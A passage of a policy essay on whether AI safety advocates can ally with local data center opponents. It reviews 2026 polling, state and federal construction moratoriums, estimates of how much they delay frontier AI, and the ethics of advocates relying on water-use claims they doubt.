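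Safety advocates can offer their allies technical knowledge, though not many votes. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous AI behavior, took part in the Hugging Face investigation, and their findings are useful to anyone who wants to hold OpenAI responsible. Safety advocates can also support other groups' bills, as Encode did on deepfake pornography. They could back a rule that lets a nurse overrule a hospital's software, for example, without giving anything up.

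AI safety groups would have trouble overcoming the suspicion that they serve the AI companies. Anthropic's political spending supports AI safety, so a critic who distrusts Anthropic has some reason to distrust its apparent allies. A safety group could refuse company money and publicly oppose Anthropic when it lobbies for weaker rules. But the group might then lose access to the people who run the company, and some advocates value that access more than a coalition with labor, environmental and anti-monopoly groups.

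No single offer would satisfy all these groups. Safety advocates could promise the building trades not to support a moratorium and ask them to stay neutral on audits, which don't threaten construction jobs. But that promise would disappoint the environmental groups and the nurses, who want construction to slow down. The nurses may be the better allies. They complain that hospitals are using "untested, unregulated AI", and safety advocates want an agency with the power to test AI before release. If the same agency had to examine hospital software as well as frontier models, the nurses would have their own reason to defend its budget.

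## What people oppose about AI, and whether it extends to safety rules

Supporters of a broad coalition often expect people who object to data centers, chatbots or automation to support AI safety regulation too. This could be because these people already favor safety rules and only need to be asked for help. It could also be because their current complaint makes them favor safety rules more than before, so that every zoning fight produces new supporters. Polls from 2026 are fairly good evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the second, which matters more to anyone deciding whether to put time into zoning fights.

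### Reasons for opposing a data center

In March 2026 Gallup asked Americans about data centers for the first time. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jeffrey M. Jones, 2026) reports that 71 percent opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence." 48 percent were strongly opposed, and only 7 percent were strongly in favor. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. The data center question allowed four answers, from strongly favor to strongly oppose. The sample was 1,000 adults, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*. Gallup appears to have asked the question as part of its regular polling, without an outside sponsor.

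In April Gallup asked a second sample, of 2,054 members of its web panel, to explain their views on data centers in their own words (Bonifield 2026, *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards*). Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent energy. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five were worried about traffic, crowding or the loss of land, and a similar share about costs such as utility bills. Most of the remaining objections were about AI.

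Heatmap's research service, Heatmap Pro, has asked a similar question four times in a year, so its polls are better for measuring change. In August 2025, 43 percent of respondents supported a data center in their area and 42 percent opposed one, according to Common Dreams. By May 2026, 71 percent were opposed. Embold Research conducted the latest poll by text message from August 8 to 13, surveying 2,045 registered voters, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Three-quarters were opposed, and 61 percent were strongly opposed. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 75 points among Democrats and by 43 among Republicans.

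The level of opposition depends a good deal on the question. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that a Public First poll of 2,007 adults, taken in almost the same week, found only 46 percent opposed to a data center in their community, with 28 percent taking neither side. Gallup offered no neutral answer, and people without a firm view tend to pick a side when they have to, so some of the 71 percent are probably not very committed. But Heatmap did not change its question, so the rise over the year is real.

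Only 8 percent of opponents live near a data center, according to Fortune's *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (2026), so the rest must have formed their opinions largely from the news, social media and other people.

Masley's view that opponents mostly object to the buildings rests largely on their written answers. He cites these answers right after the Heatmap poll, but his companion post attributes them to Gallup, and coverage of Heatmap's August survey mentions no written answers. By his account, Gallup put 14 percent of opponents under negative views of AI and 13 percent under specific concerns about it. Some people may be in both groups, so between 14 and 27 percent mentioned AI. At least 73 percent therefore explained their opposition without mentioning AI, let alone human extinction. He also cites a July Fox News poll in which voters gave their primary reason,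 with similar results.

### Whether opponents care what the building is for

Written answers record what comes to mind first, but they are less useful for finding out whether the same people would mind a building that used as much water for another purpose. Public First's survey, run with ITIF, a think tank that wants more data centers built, comes closer to answering that question because it asked whether America should build more data centers for various uses. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 18 points for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, while opponents were ahead by 2 points for training AI models. Even an office for a new AI laboratory was less popular than the banking data centers, although an office needs very little water or power.

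Seb Wride of Public First concluded that data center developers face an argument about "how fast to move on AI" as well as the usual resistance to a large building. But his firm's slides show that people focused on resources and costs when they had to choose between reasons, and that water use mattered most when they chose which data center to build (Public First, 2026).

Other researchers have found the same two patterns. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute randomly assigned people to consider a data center, a warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. According to the summary in its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people who considered a data center judged the whole AI industry, while the others weighed the facility's pros and cons. Yet when the institute asked an open-ended question, opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment" (*Data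 Center Opinion Project*). Harvard's Salata Institute concluded from a November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans that people judge data centers much as they judge other big industrial projects. Both institutes could be right, since opinion changed so much between the two surveys.

Third Way, a center-left think tank, concluded from its own research that opposition comes less from feelings about AI than from distrust of large corporations and government. Masley doubts this kind of explanation because Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which build many of the data centers, are popular. People who wanted to punish Amazon would presumably also oppose its warehouses, which Americans like. But Americans can like a company's deliveries and still distrust its promises about their water supply.

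An experiment by GoodPower, a group that wants clean energy for data centers, and the polling organization Data for Progress helps reconcile these results. The researchers described hypothetical local data center projects to people and varied the details. People's opinion of AI was the strongest predictor of whether they opposed a project. But a guarantee that their electricity rates would not rise made them more supportive, as did benefits such as home energy upgrades. Powering the site with renewable energy instead of gas made no measurable difference on its own. GoodPower's chief executive, Leah Qusba, explains the results in Heatmap's *GoodPower Is Sussing Out What People Actually Want from Data Centers*.

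A person's opinion of AI may be the best guide to whether she opposes a data center, but her power bill is most likely to change her mind, and a developer can help reduce that bill. The electrician in Michigan might still dislike chatbots after a deal on his rates, but he would have less reason to attend the next meeting, where a safety advocate might have hoped to meet him.

### Which opinion comes first

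A CBS News exit poll of thousands of voters in the November 2026 elections also links opinions of AI to opinions of data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI does more harm than good, and that these voters opposed a data center in their community. Voters who expected AI to help society were more open to one. CBS gives no percentages for this link, so readers can't tell how strong it is.

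Even a strong link would not show which opinion came first. Someone who distrusts AI might oppose a data center because of the models it will run. Someone else might oppose it because of noise, then come to distrust AI after a year of dealing with the developer. A third person might hold both opinions because they distrust all big companies. An exit poll questions each voter only once, so its results would look the same in all three cases. Only the second case is much use to an organizer who hopes local fights will create support for safety rules, because the first person was already worried about AI and the fight did not change the third person's opinion of it.

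The best evidence on how opinion has changed over time is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). The center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. Opposition to new local data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share who thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a difference too small to be meaningful.

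If opposition to data centers normally led people to want AI regulated, one would expect that 68 percent to have risen at least slightly. There was room for an increase, since almost a third of adults gave another answer. The new opposition doesn't seem to have come from growing hostility to AI either. This is the clearest evidence against carry-over so far, but four months is a short time for people to connect data centers with a law on AI models. Many of the new opponents may also have already wanted more regulation, and the question could not measure whether they now wanted it more strongly. A slower connection is still possible, because opinion of AI did get worse over a longer period. In a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, 55 percent said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely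 to Harm Them* (2026).

The Annenberg center also found that people who use AI a lot think better of it. Among heavy users, 29 percent expected it to harm the country, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. But the two groups opposed local data centers almost equally, at 60 and 64 percent. If opinions of AI were the main cause of this opposition, heavy users should have opposed them noticeably less.

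### Agreement with safety rules

Pollsters who ask about safety rules directly find large majorities for them. The most detailed results are in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, an advocacy group that describes its research as independent, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels in June. The polling company Verasight paid for its own survey of 1,690 adults the following week and reported the results in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published a poll in 2025 that asked about a pause.

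| Proposal | Share in favor | Share against, or for the alternative | Poll |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies must publish safety-test results | 89% | 11% | Verasight |
| Outsiders must review the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% | 11% | Verasight |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% | AI Policy Institute |
| Mandatory standards, instead of no regulation | 78% | 8% | AI Policy Institute |
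| Mandatory standards, instead of a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% | AI Policy Institute |
| A temporary ban on more powerful systems, instead of no regulation | 63% | 17% | AI Policy Institute |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it | 82% | 8% | AI Policy Institute |
| An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% | Not given | Future of Life Institute |

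Both advocacy groups have an interest in large numbers, but Verasight, which doesn't campaign for AI rules, got larger ones, perhaps partly because its answers add up to 100 percent with no undecided group. Gallup posed a different trade-off in a 2025 poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on American competitiveness in technology. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

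Support for a ban depends much more on how the question is asked. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63 percent chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's. When mandatory standards were also an option, only 21 percent chose the ban. Advocates of a ban could quote the first figure, and AI companies the second, as evidence of what Americans want. The 82 percent who wanted no smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it were agreeing with something close to a conditional ban on superintelligence. But almost nobody disagrees with being careful when the only choices are to agree or disagree.

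Most opponents of data centers very likely favor safety rules, since large majorities of the public hold each view. In the Annenberg survey, 61 percent of adults opposed a local data center and 68 percent wanted more AI regulation, so at least 29 percent must have held both opinions. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 41 percent would hold both. Finding that two-thirds of data center opponents want more regulation would therefore show only that they are about as likely to want it as other Americans.

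Differences between age groups are a further reason for caution. Young people are the most opposed to data centers. In the summer Annenberg survey, 70 percent of people under 30 were opposed, compared with 57 percent of those 65 and older, and Heatmap (2026) reports a similar pattern in its own polls. But older people are more concerned about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73 percent of voters 65 and older were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of voters under 35. Only half of the younger group preferred compulsory government review of AI models to voluntary review, compared with 65 percent of all voters. Verasight also found that older adults were more supportive of disclosing safety tests.

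Young people are the generation most opposed to data centers but the least interested in safety rules, which suggests that opposition to data centers doesn't regularly lead to interest in safety rules. However, the age groups in these polls are small, and the young people who oppose data centers may be the same ones who worry about AI.

### Agreement and priority

Polls on safety rules mostly measure agreement, which people can express in a few seconds without giving anything up. Salience, the priority a voter gives an issue, only becomes apparent when she has to give something up for it, such as an evening, some money or her usual party.

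Asking how strongly people feel does not solve this. In Verasight's poll, 55 percent strongly supported making companies publish safety tests, a larger share than the 48 percent in Gallup's poll who strongly opposed a local data center. Yet crowds have turned out for zoning disputes like the one in Howell Township rather than for safety testing. Residents there had a particular building to stop, a date on which officials would decide and a good chance of winning, and supporters of safety testing have rarely had any of these.

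There is less direct evidence on how much priority voters give AI. In research published by Climate Power (2026), an environmental campaign group, AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in importance to voters, although it was rising faster than any other. In the same research, 79 percent of respondents had no opinion of Anthropic, one of the leading companies that safety rules would govern. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to decide if a model was safe, 56 percent said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. These people could still support a law on model testing, but they probably would not notice if their senator voted to weaken it.

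The AI Policy Institute emphasizes that 74 percent of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue. A voter can expect this without planning to change her own vote.

Data centers have become a more prominent political issue. CBS reports that they were a major factor for more than half of voters in November, though not the most important issue. Voters could name several major factors, so the figure probably overstates how many votes data centers decided. But candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio put them at the center of their campaigns, which they would be unlikely to do with an issue that ranks 30th.

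These polls leave open whether any of the priority that voters give to data centers would transfer to a law on frontier models.

### Experiments on carry-over

The best experimental evidence is about the opposite worry, raised by Meredith Whittaker and other critics, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The experiments were mostly in the United States, but the second included 1,500 British participants.

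One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Another read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the harms were and how much they would matter.

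The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result fits the critics' fear best, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than extinction.

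This is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, although participants saw only five headlines and the researchers did not check their beliefs a month later. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of the risks of treating AI as human, points out that the finding also leaves open questions about agenda-setting and funding, which depend on how officials and donors divide their attention. A survey respondent can worry about both chatbots and runaway models, but a senator with one hearing to schedule has to choose between them.

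The finding suggests that safety advocates can mention extinction at a joint event without making the audience care less about jobs or bias. But supporters of a broad coalition need concern about jobs and power bills to lead people to support rules for frontier models. Hoes and Gilardi found that answers about existential and immediate risks formed two distinct groups, which is some reason to doubt that worry about one automatically leads to worry about the other. Their second experiment also measured support for AI governance, so in principle it could show whether headlines about immediate harms raised that support, but the article's main text does not include the comparison.

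No published experiment seems to directly test whether messages about jobs or the environment increase support for safety rules. The message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues did not show whether people who find a message about jobs compelling then want audits of AI models.

The AI Policy Institute's questions about data centers give slightly more direct evidence of whether opponents want safety rules. When the alternative was a local data center with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent of voters preferred a ban. When the alternative came with rules on AI, support for a ban fell to 38 percent, and 47 percent accepted the data center. Some opponents evidently do care how companies run the AI inside. But the rules combined protection against extreme risks with transparency and retraining for workers, so it is hard to know which part changed their minds. The result also suggests that a safety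 law could weaken opposition to data centers, which would be acceptable to advocates who mainly want the law but not to those who hope to slow construction.

A better test would not be especially hard to run. Researchers could send a random half of their participants material about electricity bills or layoffs, and send the other half something unrelated. A few weeks later, they could ask everyone to choose between a candidate from their own party who opposes compulsory testing of AI models and one from the other party who supports it. If the first kind of material led more people to cross party lines, supporters of a broad coalition would have the evidence they need. If it only made people angrier about those issues, safety advocates at a zoning hearing would still have to make the case for testing from the beginning.

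## What limits on data centers do to frontier AI

Residents who block data centers might slow frontier AI without meaning to. The limits opponents have won so far probably delay it by hours or days. A national halt might delay it by months, and what governments did with that time would then matter.

### The limits and what ends them

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state with a data center moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. She had said in May that a full halt was not under discussion, but after signing the order she campaigned on it, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). While the order is in force, the state's environmental agency must look for rules that would address complaints about how data centers operate, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*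 (2026).

The state legislature had passed a stricter bill in June that covers smaller sites and would also keep finished data centers from opening. The bill requires a study of data centers' power and water use, but the Rockefeller Institute (2026), which studies state policy, reports that the study is due no sooner than 18 months after the bill becomes law. The moratorium lasts a year, so construction could resume before the study is finished. Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto the bill, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

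Maine would have enacted a moratorium first, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill its legislature passed in April. She said she supported a temporary halt and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former mill in the town of Jay.

In August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered regulators to freeze approvals for data centers that would connect to the grid until the state completes an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). Abbott lost reelection in November. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, wants data centers to benefit their communities but does not want to stop them entirely, according to The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense*.

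About 100 towns and counties have their own moratoriums, mostly in the Midwest and the Southeast. Garofalo and Adelson add in *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy* that Ohio, Oregon and Arizona have suspended tax breaks for new data centers, which makes them more expensive to build but doesn't prohibit them.

| Measure | What it stops | What ends it | Status in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
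| New York executive order | State environmental permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more | A time limit of up to one year | In force |
| New York bill | Siting, construction and opening of sites of 20 megawatts or more | A time limit of one year | On the governor's desk |
| Maine bill | New sites of more than 20 megawatts | A fixed date, November 2027 | Dead after the governor's veto |
| Texas order | Approvals for grid connections | The end of a state audit | Issued in August |
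| Local moratoriums | Local permits, on varying terms | Usually a fixed date | About 100 adopted |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide | Federal laws on AI | Pending, with little support in Congress |

The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez differs from other measures because Congress could end its halt on data center construction only by legislating. Mother Jones (2026) calls it a significant departure from most state and local proposals because it deals with AI safety as a whole. Normally, companies keep building if Congress can't agree on rules for AI, so a company that dislikes the proposed rules only has to keep Congress from acting. Under this bill, inaction would keep construction halted, which would give the same company a reason to help pass the rules. A proposed moratorium in South Carolina would likewise last until the legislature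 adopts a "comprehensive oversight framework", but that framework would presumably cover data centers, not frontier models.

How much the halt on data center construction would help safety advocates depends on the bill's conditions for lifting it. The draft text would keep the halt in place until Congress meets every condition on the list. But according to the newsletter Science and Power, the halt would end once Congress enacted at least one of eight kinds of law, including a ban on spending taxpayers' money on data centers. If that reading is right, Congress could end the halt by passing only that ban, without any law on frontier models, and companies would lobby for whichever of the eight burdened them least.

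Under the stricter reading, by contrast, Congress might never meet all the conditions. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge calls the list a "progressive policy grab bag" and argues that tying so many problems together makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. Purser also objects that the bill's technical definition would cover ordinary cloud computing. AI made up only about a quarter of data centers' work in 2025.

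The bill also covers upgrades, so companies could not get around it by putting faster chips into existing data centers. It would ban exports of AI chips to countries that do not regulate AI sufficiently, according to Jacobin's *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Brookings reports that the bill has gained little traction, although Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has since called for a national moratorium too.

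### How much construction the opposition has stopped

According to Platformer (2026), Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted 75 projects worth $130 billion that were blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. This is the best-known count, but it combines blocked projects with those delayed by a few months, so it can't show how much computing power the country will go without.

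According to Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* (2026), the research firm Bernstein gives a larger figure, classifying 38 gigawatts of planned capacity as "stranded" by community opposition, zoning fights and regulation. That would be more than twice the roughly 15 gigawatts that American data centers now use.

The comparison is misleading because it sets plans for many years ahead against data centers already in operation. Live in the Future acknowledges that the 38-gigawatt figure doesn't separate canceled projects from relocated ones. The article places all 38 gigawatts in North America, but it also gives the stranded share as 11 percent and the worldwide pipeline of projects as 338 gigawatts. Eleven percent of 338 is about 37, so some of the stranded capacity may be outside North America. The figure is probably best treated as an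 upper limit.

Developers announce far more data centers than they build. Of about 12 gigawatts announced for the United States in 2026, only about 5 are under construction, according to Gradient Flow's *12 GW announced. 5 GW under construction. What happens next?*. Electricity is a large part of the reason. Korolov (2026) reports in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that power shortages and other constraints are delaying even more projects than moratoriums are. In Tonawanda, New York, hundreds of residents came to a meeting in June about a 300-megawatt data center, but its application was already on hold because of a backlog at the state's grid operator. The wait for a high-voltage transformer is 80 to 100 weeks, according to Live in the Future.

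The industry may also run short of money. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, cite an October estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. They also cite two estimates made after the elections. One is that 41 percent of planned capacity is in states that back a pause, and the other is that half of proposed additions are vulnerable to stricter local scrutiny. But projects vulnerable to scrutiny may still get permits, and some of these projects would have failed anyway for lack of customers.

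Opposition sometimes stops very large projects. The Prince William Digital Gateway, a $100 billion plan covering 2,100 acres in Virginia, ended when its developer withdrew its final appeal, according to Live in the Future. Whether the world ends up with less computing power depends on what the developer does with the money.

### Leakage

Leakage is the share of blocked construction that goes ahead somewhere else. For example, after a project met resistance in Memphis, the developer moved it across the state line, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. Masley thinks such moves are normal, because other counties usually compete for a project that one county rejects. He has the impression that big AI companies mostly don't bother to fight local opposition.

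People draw opposite conclusions from this. The AI Now Institute sees a collective action problem that only a federal moratorium can solve. Allison Schrager argues in the Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth* that the control states think they have is largely an illusion, since "if one state doesn't build data centers, another will".

Leakage should depend on what developers are short of. If chips and transformers are scarce but land is plentiful, a developer whose data center is rejected by one county ships them to another, and the country loses almost no computing capacity. But if grid connections are scarce, a developer who loses a connected site has to join the back of another queue, and the project may still go ahead, but years later.

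The second case is more promising for anyone who wants delay. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) built a financial model of data centers and found that "time to power" (how soon a site can start running) affects returns more than energy costs or tax incentives do. By that logic, the Texas freeze on grid connections could slow companies more than a ban in a state where few of them wanted to build. The freeze also removed, at least for a while, an alternative for developers facing restrictions elsewhere. In July, Live in the Future had recommended the Texas metropolitan areas to developers as places with no pending moratorium, and within weeks Abbott had frozen the approvals. Each additional state that restricts construction leaves fewer places for projects to go, so leakage should fall as the opposition spreads.

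Under a national moratorium, developers could build new data centers only abroad. Purser cites Singapore as a precedent. It paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022, but Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and the region's computing power kept growing. However, Singapore is a small country with large neighbors, and the United States would be much harder to replace. Purser cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. That increase is less than half of what American developers have under construction for 2026 alone.

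Foreign sites have their own risks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) names both the United Arab Emirates and Maine as places where events in spring 2026 undercut companies' assumptions about building data centers. Companies would surely build more abroad if America stopped, but they probably couldn't move everything within a year or two.

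### The delay in hours and months

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to change the economy over decades, estimates that a state that bans data centers for a year delays AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, according to Masley. The estimate assumes that companies build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. Masley considers this unrealistic, so the true delay would be shorter.

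Masley gives the result without the steps behind it, but a simple calculation shows how a delay can be so short. Suppose that progress at the frontier depends on the world's stock of AI computing power, which grows g-fold every year. A ban removes a share f of the stock that the world would otherwise have had at the end of the year. A share l of the lost construction, the leakage, goes ahead elsewhere. The net loss is then f(1 − l), and the delay is the time the stock needs to grow back to where it would have been:

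delay in years = −ln(1 − f(1 − l)) / ln g

The illustrative cases below assume that the stock triples every year, and they use round numbers for f and l rather than measured values.

| Case | Share removed (f) | Leakage (l) | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One state, most projects move | 1% | 80% | About 16 hours |
| One state, no projects move | 1% | 0% | About 3 days |
| Several large states, most projects move | 10% | 80% | About a week |
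| National halt, half the projects move abroad | 50% | 50% | About 3 months |
| National halt, no projects move | 50% | 0% | About 7.5 months |

The delays are short because the stock grows quickly. At this rate it gains about 0.3 percent a day, so the world makes up a loss of 1 percent in a little over three days.

Even 1 percent may be too high for one state. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted construction at $10 billion, a little over 1 percent of the roughly $750 billion American companies are spending on data centers this year. But sites that still need permits would not open for some time. If they would have opened in two years, the stock would be nine times as large by then, and a loss equal to 1 percent of today's stock would be only about 0.1 percent of it. With no leakage, the delay would be about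 nine hours. Narayanan may have reasoned differently, but his figure is plausible.

The formula treats a project that relocates as if it opened on time, so if moving sets a developer back a year, the delay is longer than the table shows. The formula also assumes that growth returns to its old rate after the ban. If a national policy instead held growth to a doubling each year, the stock would be more than four months behind schedule after one year and about 13 months behind after three. But if chip factories kept running during a temporary halt, companies could store the chips, install them as soon as the halt ended, and catch up quickly.

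AI also progresses because researchers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing power. A chip shortage would give them more reason to look for such methods, but they need chips to test their ideas in experiments, so a long shortage would probably slow this work too.

### Training and inference

Treating all computing power alike is the largest simplification, because safety advocates care mainly about training. Masley estimates that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no blocked project of that kind. These campuses need a lot of power and empty land but no nearby customers, so companies can build them where few people live. An exception is Colossus, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's company xAI. Residents feared that its gas turbines would worsen air quality, and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued. Winning a case like that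 could affect frontier AI more than dozens of county moratoriums.

Data centers for inference are often closer to cities and therefore to opponents. In Albany, for example, residents have protested against a proposed 180-megawatt data center, even though its developer says it would serve local customers. Masley concludes that restrictions mostly make AI slower, more expensive and less available to ordinary people, while the training he worries about continues. The public would then have less experience of what the models can do, just as they became more capable.

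But most AI chips can do either job, so a company that can't build enough inference sites must serve fewer customers or train less. Masley expects companies to protect training, while MacCarthy and Klaus expect them to cut it. MacCarthy and Klaus think the leading companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each overspends on training because it fears that a rival will get a permanent advantage. If computing power is scarce for every company, training costs more and each has less reason to fear being outspent. Companies can then use more of their chips for inference, which brings in the revenue.

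This would be good news for safety advocates, because a shortage slows careful and careless companies alike, and the usual objection to slowing down is that a careful company loses to a careless one. MacCarthy and Klaus are more convincing about companies that need revenue soon than about those that believe they are close to superintelligence. They assume that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses, and note that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model, has leveled off at about 11 percent of revenue from the company's tools. A company that expects its next model to do the work of its own researchers would presumably give up many customers before it gave up training. A shortage also favors companies that already have large data centers, so it could leave the leaders further ahead.

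A slower expansion could even help the companies. If they are building far more than they can pay for, a crash might stop frontier development for years, and a moratorium that limits overbuilding might prevent the crash. MacCarthy and Klaus quote the analyst Paul Kedrosky as saying the backlash "might save them from themselves". A safety advocate who wants less frontier training in 2030 might therefore be more likely to get it if the companies overbuilt.

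Some safety advocates would rather regulate chips than data centers. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, says that a moratorium on new data centers isn't enough. He and 26 other researchers propose to halt production of chips that can train models and to make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. If these chips were stolen or smuggled, they could not be used to advance the frontier. Governments would also have to find and replace existing chips. The researchers calculate that more than 99.9 percent could be located and governed, which is a very confident estimate given that no government has tried this.

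The plan targets frontier training much more directly than any moratorium would. But companies would still need data centers to hold the new chips, so the plan would not help the retired electrician in Michigan.

### What a delay would be for

A delay of a few months could help if researchers used it to learn how to check a model's aims, and legislators used it to write rules before the next generation of systems arrived. Sanders's office presents his bill this way, as a "reasonable pause" in the development of AI to protect humanity. A delay of 16 hours would be too short for the research or the legislation.

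Purser asks what Congress would do with the time gained by a moratorium, and would rather it took those steps now. The suggested steps include mandatory evaluations of frontier models by a government institute, strict controls on chip exports and protection for whistleblowers. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) makes a similar objection from the left, calling a block on construction a "tempting shortcut" that will not produce democratic oversight. The state moratoriums support this objection. Garofalo and Adelson, who favor them, want legislators to use the time to decide whether to keep tax breaks, who pays for power and water infrastructure, and how the public takes part in choosing sites, none of which concerns what happens inside an AI model.

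Limits on data centers could also make frontier AI more dangerous. Masley considers it lucky that training currently requires a few enormous campuses that give off a lot of heat, because outsiders can see where they are. If restrictions pushed companies into many smaller buildings, governments would find it harder to know who was training what. Size thresholds encourage this, since a developer could avoid New York's order by replacing one 200-megawatt site with five 40-megawatt sites. Splitting sites this way seems more realistic for inference than for frontier training, which works best when the chips are close together.

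Foreign training is the more serious danger. American regulators would have much less say over a campus in the Gulf than over one in Texas, which they can inspect. Purser warns that the United States would lose the leverage it gets from having the data centers at home. The export ban in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is meant to prevent this, but Purser doubts it would hold for long. Other countries would have to accept American priorities, many of them unrelated to safety, and long-lasting export controls have already pushed China to develop its own chips.

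Defenders of the moratoriums can reply that their main benefit is bargaining power, not delay. If companies badly need power and permits, a government that controls them can ask for something in return. The Carnegie Endowment's model suggests that governments could offer an earlier start, which benefits companies more than cheap energy or tax breaks. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro's standards already promise faster permits, tax incentives and coordinated state support to developers who meet the state's terms. A state could add outside safety audits to terms like these.

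In practice, a state could not ask for much, because a company that finds the audits too burdensome can build in another state, the same leakage that shortens the delay. The federal government is in a stronger position, because leaving the country costs a company far more than leaving Pennsylvania. Even a bill with no chance of passing may give the federal government some bargaining power. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Public First Action, a group that wants AI safeguards, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the White House was taking a risk by relying on very limited regulation, and that if this fails, "plan B is Bernie at the moment."

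The threat works only if companies believe that a law on frontier models would end the fight over construction. Congress could promise to lift a federal halt in exchange for mandatory testing, but it would also have to stop a hundred towns and counties from keeping their own moratoriums. Most residents who fought for those moratoriums wanted lower bills and less noise, and outside testing of AI models would give them no reason to drop the moratoriums.

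## Whether advocates may use arguments they do not believe

Many residents oppose data centers because they expect them to drain the local water supply, but many safety advocates think this fear is exaggerated. An advocate who wants these residents as allies has to decide what to do about a claim she doesn't believe.

Suppose she goes to a planning meeting to collect signatures for outside testing of AI models. A man tells the meeting that the proposed data center will use more water than the whole town. She has read the permit application and thinks it will use about as much as a golf course. She could do any of four things:

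- Stay silent. She lets the claim pass and talks to him about testing.
- Stand beside him. She joins his campaign, knowing that he will keep making the claim in his own name.
- Repeat the claim. In the next town she tells people that data centers drain towns, because it gets signatures.
- Argue from his premise. She tells him that she doubts his figure, but that anyone who thinks a company would secretly drain a town should want outsiders to test its models.

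Repeating the claim is the only plainly dishonest option, but staying silent about it or allying with him can come close. If she puts her group's name on a leaflet that includes his figure, she is making the claim too. If he asks her whether the figure is right and she changes the subject, she is helping to mislead him.

### How much water data centers use

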